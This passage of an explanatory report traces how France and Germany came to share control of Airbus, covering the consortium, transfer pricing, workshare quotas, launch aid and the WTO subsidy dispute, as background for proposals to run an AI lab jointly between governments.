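# How France and Germany shared control of Airbus, and what it implies for a jointly run AI lab

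## How Airbus grew from a government project into a company

Airbus SE is a European manufacturer of airliners, helicopters, military aircraft and satellites. It employs about 165,000 people. Its legal seat is in the Netherlands, its main office is outside Toulouse in southern France, and its shares trade in Paris, Frankfurt and Madrid. The French and German states each own just under 11 per cent of Airbus, and the Spanish state owns about 4 per cent.

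Airbus began in 1967 as an agreement between three governments to develop a single aircraft. In 1970 it became a consortium, in which national firms worked together but kept their own factories and accounts. It became a company in the usual sense thirty years later. The French and German sides have held equal or almost equal shares for nearly all of this history. This rule, known as parity, was not in the first agreement and came about partly by accident.

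### The airliner market of the 1960s

When European governments began to discuss a joint airliner in the mid-1960s, the American manufacturers Boeing, Douglas (McDonnell Douglas after a 1967 merger) and Lockheed led the market. American firms made more than 80 per cent of world sales, according to Airbus's own history. European firms had built capable jets, including the British Comet and Trident and the French Caravelle, made by Sud Aviation, but even the best-selling European models had short production runs by American standards.

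Short production runs are ruinous for airliner manufacturers because they spend so much before the first sale. Suppose a new airliner costs $1 billion to design, test and certify. A manufacturer that sells 500 must recover $2 million on each, while one that sells 100 must recover $10 million on each and still compete for the same customers. American manufacturers could count on a large home market of airlines to reach 500 sales, but no European manufacturer had a home market that large.

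The British government reached this conclusion officially in 1965, through a committee of inquiry under Lord Plowden. Frederick Mulley, the aviation minister, presented its findings to Parliament the following February, in a debate recorded in Hansard (1966). The committee argued chiefly that the British home market was too small to bear the initial costs of developing and producing aircraft. Much of the public money spent on launching new civil aircraft had never been recovered through sales. The committee recommended collaboration, above all with other European countries.

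Britain's aircraft industry employed about 250,000 people, and Mulley expected that even after a cut to 200,000 it would be about twice the size of the French one. If an industry that large could not go on alone, the French and German industries had little hope of doing so. For the largest and most complex aircraft, the committee doubted that even several European partners together would have a big enough market, and it advised buying American. Mulley told Parliament that this went too far. Later accounts of Airbus tend to leave out this part of the committee's argument.

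Meanwhile, European firms were planning aircraft that would compete for the same customers. Sud Aviation had a 200-seat design called the Galion. The British Aircraft Corporation was proposing an aircraft of similar size, and its British rival Hawker Siddeley was working on a stretched Trident and, with two French firms, a wide-body called the HBN 100. It was becoming clear that if the firms built them all, none would sell enough to cover its costs.

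The three governments cooperated because of cost, but each also had its own aim. France had a strong airframe industry and meant to lead the design. Britain wanted the engine work for Rolls-Royce. West Germany wanted to rebuild its civil aircraft industry, which the Second World War had destroyed. These aims were more or less compatible at the start because the countries wanted different parts of the same aircraft.

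### From an agreement to a consortium

On 25 July 1967, ministers from the three countries agreed to start jointly developing a short-to-medium-range "airbus", then a general term for a large, cheap-to-run airliner. John Stonehouse, a minister at the British Ministry of Technology, described the terms to Parliament the next day (Hansard, 1967). Sud Aviation would lead work on the airframe and Rolls-Royce on the engines. Experts had forecast world demand for 1,000 aircraft of this type by 1985, including 400 to 450 in the United States. The partners hoped to sell about 300.

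Full development would follow in about a year, but only if the three national airlines promised to buy the aircraft and the industrial arrangements looked efficient. Robert Carr, a Conservative member of Parliament, asked what safeguards the ministers had agreed against one partner walking out. Stonehouse answered that there could be none during the first stage.

Ministers signed the formal memorandum of understanding in Bonn on 26 September that year, according to Stonehouse's statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard. (Airbus's company history places the signing in London, probably by mistake, since historians also give Bonn.) The memorandum gave France and Britain 37.5 per cent of the work each and West Germany 25 per cent, which made Germany the junior partner at the outset.

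The British government withdrew from the Airbus programme in April 1969, worried about cost and having lost the engine work it wanted. West Germany offered to pay up to half the cost if France would do the same, and France accepted. On 29 May 1969, at the Paris Air Show, the French transport minister Jean Chamant and the German economics minister Karl Schiller signed an agreement to go ahead. Germany's share of the project had risen from a quarter to half in under two years. Parity between France and Germany dates from this agreement, and it resulted at least as much from Britain's withdrawal as from any theory of how to run an aircraft company.

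The consortium, Airbus Industrie, followed on 18 December 1970. Its founders used a French legal form, the *groupement d'intérêt économique* (GIE), which allows independent firms to pool part of their business without merging. Airbus Industrie handled every stage of selling the aircraft, from market research to after-sales service, and coordinated the technical work that the partner firms did in their own plants (Juilliet, Kechidi and Olivier, 2021, *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)*). Selling was the larger job, and 60 per cent of its staff still worked in commercial functions in June 1994. The partners both owned and supplied the consortium, so they had a conflict of interest for as long as it existed.

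Juilliet and colleagues call Airbus the first successful international cooperation programme in which no industrial partner held dominant power. Britain and France had already developed the supersonic Concorde on a similarly equal footing, but they lost a great deal of money on it.

### The partner firms and their owners

Four firms eventually made up the consortium, and their ties to their governments differed.

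Aérospatiale represented France. The French government had formed the company in January 1970 by merging Sud Aviation with two other firms. The government both sponsored the project and owned the company doing France's share of the work.

West Germany's partner in the consortium was Deutsche Airbus, which German manufacturers had set up in September 1967 to coordinate their work on the project. When the consortium began, the Munich firm Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB) owned 65 per cent of Deutsche Airbus and the German-Dutch firm VFW-Fokker owned 35 per cent. Around 1990 the business passed to the carmaker Daimler-Benz, whose aerospace arm was called DASA. The German government paid for much of the development, but it acted through private industry and for decades held no stake comparable to the French state's. This difference between French state ownership and German state financing led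 to many of the later quarrels.

Construcciones Aeronáuticas (CASA), which belonged largely to the Spanish state, joined in 1971 with a 4.2 per cent stake. That left the French and German partners with 47.9 per cent each.

Britain was the last country to join the consortium. Its government had left the project, but Hawker Siddeley, a private company, had continued to supply the wings without holding a share. In 1977 the British government nationalised Hawker Siddeley and merged it with other firms to form British Aerospace, which joined as a full partner on 1 January 1979 with 20 per cent. The French and German shares fell to 37.9 per cent each. The government sold British Aerospace to private investors during the 1980s, and the firm became BAE Systems in 1999.

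### From a consortium to a listed company

By the 1990s Airbus had outgrown the consortium, which its founders had designed to build one aircraft. It was now selling a family of aircraft under a single brand. The end of the Cold War had also shrunk defence budgets, and most of the partner firms made weapons as well as airliners. John Weston of British Aerospace complained in 1997 that Europe was supporting three times as many contractors as the United States on less than half the budget. Governments wanted their national firms to merge across borders.

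The first merger that nearly happened was between British Aerospace and DASA, whose heads reached an agreement in December 1998. Aérospatiale had reason to dislike the idea, because if the partners turned Airbus Industrie into a normal company, the combined British-German firm would hold 57.9 per cent of it and could outvote the French. The merger fell through within weeks because British Aerospace chose to buy Marconi Electronic Systems, a British defence electronics business that unexpectedly came up for sale.

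DASA then agreed to merge with CASA in June 1999 and with Aérospatiale-Matra in October. The French company had itself been formed by merging Aérospatiale with Matra, the defence and technology business of the private Lagardère group, so the French side now had a private owner alongside the state. The combined company, the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company (EADS), began operating in July 2000 as the second-largest aerospace company in the world after Boeing. This was the second time that a British decision not to take part had left France and Germany as the two principal owners.

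EADS held 80 per cent of Airbus and BAE Systems held the other 20. In 2001 they replaced the consortium with Airbus SAS, a simplified joint-stock company under French law, and transferred their Airbus factories to it in exchange for shares. One legal entity now owned the plants and employed the engineers and sales force, thirty years after the first agreement to sell aircraft together. BAE Systems sold its stake in October 2006 for £1.87 billion, well below what it had expected, because Airbus had announced serious delays to its new A380 during the sale. EADS was therefore the sole owner when the House of Commons Trade and Industry Committee (2007) examined Airbus the following year.

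The changes of name after that are easy to confuse, because the parent took on the name of its subsidiary.

| Date | Step | Who owned Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| September 1967 | Memorandum of understanding between France, Britain and West Germany | No lasting joint company yet |
| May 1969 | Franco-German agreement, after Britain's withdrawal | No lasting joint company yet |
| December 1970 | Airbus Industrie, a consortium (GIE) | Aérospatiale and Deutsche Airbus, half each; CASA from 1971; British Aerospace from 1979 |
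| July 2000 | French, German and Spanish partners merge into EADS | EADS 80 per cent, BAE Systems 20 per cent |
| 2001 | Airbus SAS replaces the consortium | EADS 80 per cent, BAE Systems 20 per cent |
| October 2006 | BAE Systems sells its stake | EADS |
| 2014 | EADS becomes Airbus Group NV, a Dutch company | Airbus Group |
| 2015 | Airbus Group NV becomes Airbus Group SE, a company under EU law | Airbus Group |
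| 2017 | Airbus Group absorbs Airbus SAS and becomes Airbus SE | Shareholders of Airbus SE |

### The commercial record

For most of its first decade, Airbus looked like a failure. Its first aircraft, the A300, flew in October 1972 and entered service in May 1974, in the middle of an oil crisis. By November 1974, airlines had placed only 19 firm orders. From December 1975 to May 1977 they placed none. Finished aircraft stood unsold at Toulouse, and some officials proposed closing the programme.

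Airbus overcame its early difficulties by selling to an American airline. In 1977 it leased four A300s to Eastern Air Lines as a trial, and Eastern found that they burned 30 per cent less fuel than its three-engined Lockheed jets. Eastern ordered 23 in April 1978. The smaller A320, launched in 1984, had more than 400 orders before it first flew. Airbus had delivered 561 A300s when production ended in 2007, well above the 300 or so that ministers had hoped for in 1967, though over a much longer period.

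Airbus is now the larger of the world's two main airliner manufacturers. The figures below come from the 2025 annual results of Airbus (2026) and Boeing (2026).

| 2025 | Airbus | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | €73.4 billion | $89.5 billion |
| Revenue from commercial aircraft | €52.6 billion | $41.5 billion |
| Commercial aircraft delivered | 793 | 600 |
| Commercial aircraft on order at year-end | 8,754 | more than 6,100 |
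| Operating result, commercial aircraft | €4.6 billion profit | $7.1 billion loss |

Boeing's total revenue is higher because its defence and services businesses are about twice the size of Airbus's helicopter, defence and space divisions. In airliners, Airbus is ahead on every measure. The comparison somewhat favours Airbus, since Boeing was still recovering from a very bad period and had delivered only 348 aircraft in 2024.

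Airbus's current difficulty is building aircraft fast enough. It set a target of about 870 deliveries for 2026 and had made 621 by the end of October, up from 585 at the same point in 2025, according to Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026). In early December, Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026) reported that Airbus needed 160 more deliveries that month. Its best month so far is December 2019, with 138 deliveries, and the German trade site airliners.de expected it to miss the target (*Airbus wird sein Auslieferungsziel wohl verfehlen, Boeing schafft die 737-Vorgabe nicht*, 2026).

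Airbus met its original aim, which was to let governments compete jointly against American manufacturers they could not compete with separately. That success does not prove that its owners governed it well. Public loans helped pay for its aircraft, and Boeing's mistakes helped sell them. In 2006 and 2007, the company's division into national camps contributed to a crisis that cost it billions of euros and led to the departure of several chief executives.

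How the governments shared control is harder to explain. Each wanted jobs and technical knowledge on its own soil and considered aerospace too important to leave in foreign hands, but none could pay for or direct the whole project alone. The general question is how governments with competing interests can jointly control a firm whose technology they all consider strategic.

People who plan publicly backed AI labs have begun to ask the same question, and several recent proposals name Airbus as their model. Airbus appeals to them partly because AI today resembles the aircraft industry of the 1960s, in that American companies lead the field and catching up costs more than most countries are willing to pay alone. Some planners also want joint control for a reason that Airbus's founders never had to consider. They think the technology itself may be dangerous and want more than one government to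 have a say in how far and how fast it develops.

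## The 1970 consortium and its conflict of interest

The firms that owned Airbus Industrie also supplied it, so their interest as owners in having the consortium buy cheaply conflicted with their interest as suppliers in being paid well.

The fullest inside account is *Les programmes Airbus* (2025), a history from IRSEM, a French defence research institute. Its author, Georges Ville, was the consortium's finance director from 1974 to 1986. He helped write most of the consortium's rules and openly defends them, so his admissions of failure are more credible than his praise.

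### How the consortium worked

*G.I.E. Airbus Industrie*, a company profile from the 1980s, describes the GIE as a type of unlimited partnership that French winegrowers and building contractors commonly used. Airbus Industrie owned little more than its premises, a flight simulator and the Super Guppies, the cargo aircraft that carried wings and fuselage sections between factories. It had about 200 staff when development of the A300 ended, many of them on loan from the partners. The partners kept the factories, the design offices and nearly all the engineers.

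The partners were also jointly liable for the consortium's debts, without limit. If Airbus Industrie could not pay a supplier or honour a guarantee, the creditor could pursue any partner for the full amount, whatever its share. Boeing at first used the unfamiliar legal form against Airbus, telling airlines that Airbus was an irresponsible political consortium. Airlines came to like the form because all the partner firms were liable for Airbus Industrie's contracts.

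Each partner sent one representative to an assembly of members, which approved the accounts and appointed the chief executive. A supervisory board oversaw the management. Aérospatiale and Deutsche Airbus each had five seats on it, and CASA had one after it joined. The Bavarian politician Franz Josef Strauss chaired the board from 1970 until his death in 1988, while the chief executive was always French.

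Strategic decisions required every member to agree, so CASA, with a 4.2 per cent share, could in principle block a decision as effectively as Aérospatiale, whose share was nine times as large. The shares determined how the partners divided profits and losses, but mattered much less for who could overrule whom. *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie* quotes an official who said that nothing could happen on Concorde without unanimity, but that at Airbus the partners "had to be unanimous to stop us". That overstates what the statutes allowed, though managers did have wide freedom within board-approved limits.

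The money from a sale reached the partners in four steps:

1. Airbus Industrie signed a contract with an airline, at a price in dollars.
2. It bought the engines and a few other items from outside suppliers. It bought the main sections of the aircraft from the partners, paying each a fixed transfer price, also in dollars.
3. It paid its own running costs, which were mostly for sales and support.
4. It divided the remaining profit or loss among the partners according to their shares.

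The partners took years to agree on these rules. In May 1974 the consortium received 62 million francs for the first aircraft it delivered to Air France, but had no procedure for sharing the money. Ville, three weeks into his job, sent all of it to Aérospatiale, which had spent far more than Deutsche Airbus on equipment for the aircraft. Deutsche Airbus called this disloyal and stopped financing the consortium. Aérospatiale then stopped too, and Ville announced that he would pass on no more revenue until the partners reached an agreement.

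Payments within Airbus stayed frozen for more than two years. Ville thinks the freeze helped, because it forced the firms to send negotiators with the authority to commit them. The board approved the principles in September 1976, and in March 1978 the heads of the firms agreed to apply the detailed contracts but never signed them. Governments had to approve the contracts first and, according to IRSEM, never replied, probably because approval might have committed them to more spending. Airbus therefore ran on unsigned contracts for over twenty years.

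### Why each partner wanted a high price

The partners first tried to base payments on their actual costs, but this required opening their accounts to one another, which none of them would do. From 1974 they instead negotiated transfer prices in a working group of cost experts from every firm. It was nicknamed the "wise men committee" in English, but the French called it the liars' committee because its members would say anything to support a bargaining position. Talks often continued after production had begun, and the consortium paid provisional prices until they ended.

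Each partner had an incentive to charge the consortium more for its section. Suppose a partner persuades the consortium to pay €1 million more, while the partner's costs and the price of the aircraft stay the same. (The consortium used dollars.) The partner receives the full €1 million as a supplier but, as an owner, bears only its share of the €1 million fall in the consortium's profit. Aérospatiale, with 37.9 per cent, would gain €621,000 net, and the other three partners would lose that amount between them.

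| Partner | Share | Net gain if it alone adds €1 million | Net result if all four add €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aérospatiale | 37.9% | €621,000 | −€516,000 |
| Deutsche Airbus | 37.9% | €621,000 | −€516,000 |
| British Aerospace | 20% | €800,000 | +€200,000 |
| CASA | 4.2% | €958,000 | +€832,000 |

The smaller a partner's share, the more it gains from raising its price, because the others bear more of the cost. If all four partners each raise their price by €1 million, the gains and losses sum to zero. The two largest partners are worse off than if nobody had raised prices, because together they bear about three-quarters of the cost but receive only half of the money. But neither gains by holding back. Aérospatiale, for example, loses €621,000 if it gives up its own increase, whatever the others do.

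The partners did have some protection. One firm's gain was another's loss, so each had good reason to challenge the others' figures, and they negotiated in the same room. But they had no way to check those figures.

### Hidden costs and bad decisions

High transfer prices moved money from one partner to another, but the greater harm was that nobody knew what an aircraft cost to build. Suppose the true cost is €50 million, transfer prices and other charges add up to €54 million, and an airline offers €52 million. The partners together would make €2 million from the sale, but the consortium's books would show a €2 million loss, so a sales director who trusted the books would turn the order down.

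Ville solved this by leaving cost out of the decision. From 1976 the consortium compared each offer with a reference price for a standard version of the aircraft, and the partners had to approve any offer below an agreed floor. The method was quick and survived several attempts to replace it, but the consortium could not use it to work out whether a sale made money. Each partner could work out only its own result, by adding the profit on its section to its share of the consortium's profit or loss.

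Outsiders knew even less, because a GIE did not have to publish an annual report. The profile *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie* quotes a Boeing executive as saying, "The Airbus partners aren't just hiding numbers; they don't know them." Boeing had an interest in saying so, but Ville's account largely supports the claim. The profile cites an outside estimate of $7 billion to $10 billion in accumulated losses by the mid-1980s. The consortium's own books showed losses of $650 million at the end of 1978, a figure that depended on the transfer prices the partners had negotiated.

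The partners' separate interests also led to bad decisions. Early in 1977, after more than a year without orders, Deutsche Airbus insisted on cutting production from two aircraft a month to one. The statutes gave it no right to decide this alone, but no other plant made its sections, so the rest of production had to slow down too. The board approved the cut in February, after it had taken effect. Orders recovered within months, but the consortium needed two years to return to two aircraft a month and four to make up the lost output. Félix Kracht, the production director, said in 1979 that this was the only mistake in the running of the programme so far.

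Ville's own history suggests that the unanimity rule delayed at least one strategic decision, although he argues that it never blocked one. Airlines wanted a shorter version of the A320, but Aérospatiale and Deutsche Airbus held it back because both had regional aircraft businesses and hoped to meet that demand with a 100-seat aircraft built with China. The partners did not launch the shorter version, the A319, until June 1993, more than three years after the longer A321.

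In 1988 a committee of four experts, one from each partner country, recommended that the consortium combine the financial results of its programmes to make the costs visible. The partners created a finance post to do this, but they refused to share any information about their costs with the people who held it. Two British executives held the post in turn and, according to IRSEM, neither managed to establish its authority.

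### What the loose form did well

Secrecy about costs had one advantage. Once the partners had fixed a price, a firm that found a cheaper way to build its section kept the whole saving, whereas it would have kept nothing if the consortium had reimbursed costs. Ville blames open accounts for the poor efficiency of Concorde and of joint military projects. He reports that Airbus halved its unit costs between 1986 and 1999, while deliveries rose from 29 a year to 294. Fixed prices probably contributed, though a tenfold rise in output would have cut unit costs under almost any system.

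The form also gave engineers and salesmen unusual freedom. In August 1969, before the consortium legally existed, Kracht visited the Californian firm that was building the first Super Guppy and ordered it on the spot for $17 million. He had no authority to spend that much, and the partners later reproached him. But the firm was close to bankruptcy and would have stopped work if he had waited for their approval, leaving Airbus without a practical way to move large sections to Toulouse.

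The lease to Eastern Air Lines in 1977 followed a similar pattern. Roger Béteille, who ran the technical side of the consortium, preferred leasing four aircraft at a low rent to leaving them parked, and the partners complained but then agreed. According to Ville, it was normal for Airbus Industrie to commit its partners' resources and for the partners to protest but pay. A management that owned the factories might have been more cautious about both decisions.

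Above all, the consortium form let its members build the first aircraft without having to value factories, merge workforces or give up national companies. In 1970, neither government would likely have accepted a full merger to build an aircraft that almost no airline had ordered.

### How partners left and joined

Britain left the Airbus project in April 1969, before the consortium existed. Tony Benn, the technology minister, said the government preferred to spend its money on the Rolls-Royce engine for an American airliner, the Lockheed L-1011. British officials had also been promoting a rival British-led aircraft, the BAC 311.

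France and Germany were already discussing an equal partnership when Britain left. German officials had asked for parity in December 1968 because they did not want to be the junior partner again, and in January ministers from both countries had said they were interested in continuing as equals. Germany's offer to pay half came out of these talks.

The wing still had to be paid for. Hawker Siddeley, which stayed on as a subcontractor, put in some of its own money, and the German government paid for much of the rest, partly because German factories had too little of the development work to justify an equal contribution. The governments had understood that Hawker Siddeley would share the programme's risk, but it turned out to be offering only a cash advance, and the partner firms had to carry the risk. Ville says he never learned whether the misunderstanding was deliberate.

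After Britain left, the drafters of the 1969 agreement tried to make withdrawal practically impossible. They included no procedure for it, so a government that wanted to leave would have no agreed terms for doing so. The agreement also kept France and Germany equal if other countries joined.

Members still looked for partners outside Airbus. In 1976 the French government approved studies for a 150-seat airliner with the American manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. A French minister advised the head of Airbus Industrie not to tell the Germans, because the project was too lucrative to share. The talks failed in March 1977 because the Americans would treat the French only as subcontractors. A former adviser at the transport ministry later told Ville that officials had been prepared to break up Airbus for the deal.

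Joining was easier, and the terms were often improvised. Spain received its 4.2 per cent share in return for a promise that its airline Iberia would buy 30 aircraft. That was one-twelfth of the 360 the partners planned to build, and they gave Spain half that fraction. Iberia signed for only four, with options on eight more, and cancelled about two years later, but CASA kept its share.

British Aerospace's return in 1979 took much harder bargaining. Boeing had offered it work on the wing of the 757, and the prime minister, James Callaghan, preferred that option, but the company chose Airbus, where it would be a partner. Béteille had meanwhile set up a Franco-German team to design a wing without the British, believing that the best way to keep them was to show that Airbus could manage alone. France wanted British Airways to buy Airbus aircraft in return for Britain's entry, but the airline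 ordered Boeings. The governments settled for an order of ten A300s from Laker Airways, a small British carrier. When Laker went bankrupt in 1982, British Aerospace and Aérospatiale, which had guaranteed its financing, lost heavily.

British Aerospace paid $50 million for its 20 per cent stake, a price based on the consortium's net assets, and did not have to take on a share of the $650 million in past losses. The partner firms negotiated the agreement without showing the draft to Airbus Industrie, and one careless clause led to an arbitration in 1991 that cost Aérospatiale and Deutsche Airbus more than $100 million.

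### Why conversion to a company took so long

The four experts who reported in 1988 had named a single integrated company as the eventual goal. A second group reached the same conclusion in March 1992. By then Jean Pierson, the consortium's chief executive, was arguing for a conventional company, and he told a Toulouse newspaper that the GIE had reached its "genetic limits". The immediate result was modest. An executive committee gained more power and could take most operational decisions by majority vote.

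A third group reported in April 1996. Under pressure from their governments, the partners signed a memorandum in January 1997 that committed them to creating a company. Ville says its wording was vague enough for each partner to read it as it liked, and that nobody could have based the conversion on it.

Some of the obstacles were practical. The partners would have to put their factories into the new company in exchange for shares, so they had to agree on what each factory was worth after decades of hiding its running costs. Aérospatiale still belonged to the French state, and the British and German firms did not want the state as a fellow shareholder. Ville suspects that these firms also attacked the consortium to weaken Aérospatiale's central place in it. Airlines did not want to exchange the partners' unlimited guarantee for a claim on a single company.

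The hardest problem in converting the consortium into an ordinary company was control. The consortium required unanimity, which protected every partner, so it hardly mattered whether a partner held 37.9 per cent or 20. In an ordinary company, shares carry votes and a majority can decide. After conversion, the percentages that the partners had agreed for sharing profits would therefore also determine their political power.

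This became urgent in 1998, when British Aerospace and DASA negotiated a merger that would have given them 57.9 per cent of the company that Airbus was to become. In response, Aérospatiale halted the talks on conversion and demanded an equal split between itself and the merged firm. It could do this because the consortium's old rules still applied, and they required Aérospatiale's consent to any conversion.

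The dispute ended in January 1999, when British Aerospace chose Marconi over DASA. Its chairman, Richard Evans, said in 2004 that he had feared an American company would buy Marconi and challenge the merged British-German firm. Ville believes that British Aerospace used the Germans as a decoy to put pressure on Marconi's owner. The dates fit Evans's account somewhat better, since his talks with DASA began in July 1998, five months before Marconi came up for sale.

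Airbus could become a single company only after three of its four partners had merged into EADS. That left two owners to satisfy instead of four, and the French and German sides had settled the balance between them inside EADS. EADS and BAE Systems completed the legal and tax formalities in July 2001, thirteen years after a report first recommended the change.

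## How work and public money were divided between countries

The shares that governments and firms agreed in the 1960s settled who would pay for Airbus, but not which country would build which part of the aircraft. Roger Béteille and Félix Kracht, the project's technical and production heads, drew up this division of work, or workshare. Airbus (2019) describes it as the basis of the production system the company still uses.

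### Béteille's division of the aircraft

Two earlier joint projects had shown the need to avoid duplicating work. Britain and France assembled Concorde on two lines, at Toulouse and at Filton near Bristol. France and Germany assembled the Transall, a military transport, on three lines. Julian Moxon wrote in *Flight International*, when the Airbus consortium was about to become a company, that the partners in these projects also tended to keep their own suppliers and so paid twice for the same skills.

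Béteille made each firm a specialist in one part of the aircraft. On the A300, France built the cockpit, the control systems and some of the fuselage, and Germany built other fuselage sections. Britain made the wings, the Netherlands made their flaps and spoilers, and Spain made the horizontal tailplane, according to American Compass (2023), a think tank that favours industrial policy. Final assembly took place in Toulouse.

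Each firm delivered its section with the electrical, hydraulic and cabin fittings already installed, so workers in Toulouse mainly had to join the sections and connect their systems. Moxon reports that final assembly took only 4 per cent of the working hours that went into an Airbus.

This division of work was good engineering because one plant made the wings for every aircraft and so benefited from the whole production run. It also made the politics easier. Because 96 per cent of the hours were spent outside the assembly lines, a country could have a large share of the work without having one.

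Béteille said that he wanted to use all the available talent "without worrying about the colour of the flag". His choice of wing maker supports this claim. Hawker Siddeley remained responsible for the wings even after the British government left the project, because Béteille admired its work on the Trident.

### Competence and quotas

Airbus divided work by both competence and quota. Dividing by competence means that work goes to whichever firm does it best and moves if another firm becomes better. Under a quota, countries receive work in proportion to what they contribute, and it moves only when the contributions change. Quotas became more important at Airbus as the partners formalised their shares. In June 1968, before the consortium, the partner firms set up a company called Airbus International. *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)* records that they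 divided its capital in the same proportions as the work in the governments' 1967 memorandum.

British Aerospace's work on the A320 shows how a quota operated. The company owned 20 per cent of the consortium, but its wing work came to only 17 per cent of the total value, so the partners made up the difference with more wing work, which it already knew how to do. The extra work may have been fitting out the wings. FlightGlobal reports that the Broughton factory in Wales fully equipped the wings of the A320 family, whereas Airbus flew wide-body wings from Broughton to Bremen to have their control surfaces fitted, and then to Toulouse. A manufacturer that did not have to divide work by country would probably have avoided the stop in Bremen.

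Quotas also limited how far the partners could reorganise. Each of Moxon's examples of rationalisation took place within a single country. Hamburg took over the front fuselage sections from Bremen, for instance, and the French plants redivided work among themselves. Moving the same work across a border would have changed the national shares.

The A380 was far larger than any earlier Airbus, and the company considered other ways of building its sections. It kept the existing specialist sites because they had worked well and because, a manufacturing manager told Moxon, changing them would have been extremely difficult. But the new fuselage sections weighed up to 44 tonnes, too much for the existing transport system, so Airbus planned to send a ship from Hamburg to Wales for the wings, then to Saint-Nazaire and Bordeaux for the French and Spanish parts. Barges would carry the load up the Garonne,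 and lorries would take it the last 200 kilometres to Toulouse at night.

It is hard to say how much this geographic division of work cost, because plants tend to become good at the work that quotas assign them. After thirty years of making every Airbus wing, the British plants were probably the best place to make the next one, whatever the original reason for choosing them. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a jointly owned AI company, argues that specialisation made Airbus efficient and that the company's members should divide tasks by comparative advantage, with each taking on what it does relatively best. Béteille chose Hawker Siddeley in roughly this way, but comparative advantage does not explain why British Aerospace needed another three percentage points of the work on the A320.

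### How launch aid worked

In 1967 the three governments agreed to pay the entire cost of developing the aircraft, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. They mainly used launch aid, a government loan for developing a new aircraft, which the manufacturer repaid through a levy on each aircraft delivered. One or more of France, Germany, Spain and Britain lent money for every Airbus family from the A300 to the A380.

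Suppose a government lends €600 million and charges a levy of €2 million per aircraft. It recovers its money after 300 deliveries. If the manufacturer sells only 150, the government receives €300 million and writes off the rest. A bank would still want the full €600 million, and would charge high interest because the aircraft might sell poorly. With launch aid, taxpayers carried much of that risk, and governments charged less interest than a bank would have.

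A government can lose money on a loan that is repaid in full. If the government gets its €600 million back after twelve years without interest, and money is worth 5 per cent a year to it, the repayment was worth only about €334 million on the day it made the loan. Launch aid carried interest, so the real loss was smaller, but this loss in value is why the two sides could argue for years about loans that Airbus was repaying.

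Each government lent to its own national firm, so a German government loan to Deutsche Airbus paid mostly for engineering in Germany. The loan did not need to specify where the work would be done. This arrangement also made later changes difficult, since moving a section of the aircraft to another country would have raised the question of which government would pay to develop it.

Governments usually paid for work in their own countries. An exception was the German money that went into the wing made by Hawker Siddeley, a British company, but few governments would fund work abroad for long. Britain also became a lender after British Aerospace joined the consortium.

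The German government also protected its partner firm against a falling dollar. Airlines paid in dollars, while most of Deutsche Airbus's costs were in marks. Before Daimler-Benz took over the risky airliner business in 1989, it demanded a long-term exchange-rate guarantee from the government. Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, wrote that the guarantee could become a sizable subsidy if the dollar stayed below 1.80 marks. At 1.60, a fuselage section priced at $10 million would bring in 16 million marks instead of 18 million. Klepper expected the government to pay about 240 million marks for 1990 alone. The other partners faced the same kind of currency risk, but this guarantee covered only the German firm.

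### The WTO dispute

The United States and the European Community agreed in 1992 on a formula that balanced American grants to aircraft makers against repayable European loans. Each side later accused the other of breaking it. Airbus' *WTO EU/US Trade Dispute Concerning Alleged Subsidies* (2019) points to a large package of support from Washington State for the Boeing 787. In October 2004, after Airbus had overtaken Boeing in aircraft deliveries, the American government complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about launch aid and other European support (case DS316).

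The complaint covered more than 300 alleged subsidies over almost forty years. Besides launch aid, it listed debt forgiveness, share purchases, research grants and public spending on A380 factory sites, according to *Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*, from the Office of the United States Trade Representative. Spending on a factory site ties work to a place even more directly than a loan does.

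The United States had to show several things. A government must have contributed money or something else of value, on better terms than the market offered. The support must have gone to a particular firm or industry, or the rules on subsidies would not apply. It must also have harmed American interests. A WTO panel ruled in June 2010, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on the appeals in May 2011. Lester (2011), in *The WTO EC*, describes the results, of which these matter most here:

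| American claim | Result after appeal |
|---|---|
| Launch aid was a subsidy that harmed Boeing | Largely upheld: Boeing had lost sales and market share |
| Loans from the European Investment Bank (EIB) were unlawful subsidies | Rejected: the loans were not specific to Airbus |
| Some launch aid was a prohibited export subsidy | Undecided: the Appellate Body rejected the panel's legal test but could not apply its own |
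| Launch aid as a whole was an unlawful programme | Not considered: the United States had not properly included it in the case |

The WTO objected to how the governments had provided these particular loans, not to launch aid itself, so Europe could go on lending if it changed the terms. The WTO also had no reason to rule on where Airbus placed its work, because a government could lend at a full commercial rate and still keep jobs at home.

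The two sides then argued about whether Europe had complied. The Appellate Body later ruled that it had not, because Boeing was still losing sales of wide-body and very large aircraft, according to ADS Group's *WTO reports on EU compliance in commercial aircraft dispute*. The United States imposed tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods after the WTO authorised it to retaliate in October 2019. In a parallel case, the WTO found that Boeing had also received unlawful subsidies, so the European Union imposed tariffs of its own. The tariffs fell largely on industries unrelated to aircraft.

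In June 2021 the US and the EU suspended the tariffs for five years, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Understanding on a Cooperative Framework for Large Civil Aircraft* (2021). By then the tariffs covered a combined total of about $11.5 billion of goods. The truce was due to expire in July 2026, but the EU extended it. Air Freight News' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*, a Reuters report from that month, describes the extension as indefinite, although Washington had not yet officially confirmed an extension on its side.

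The dispute nearly restarted at once. On 29 June 2026, four days after the EU had adopted the extension, the EIB announced €3 billion in loans to Airbus, the EIB's largest corporate loan ever. Boeing complained, and on 26 October the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that he still had no details and that the loan risked breaking the truce. *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that this could also endanger the wider transatlantic trade deal. The EU rejected the accusation. It has a reasonable legal argument, since EIB lending was the only kind of support that the original panel did not find specific to Airbus. But that ruling concerned earlier loans, and the terms of this one could differ.

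### Toulouse against Hamburg

Final assembly accounted for a small share of the working hours, but the partners fought over it harder than over most other work. It was the most visible part of the job, and a country with an assembly line could say it built aircraft rather than just supplying parts.

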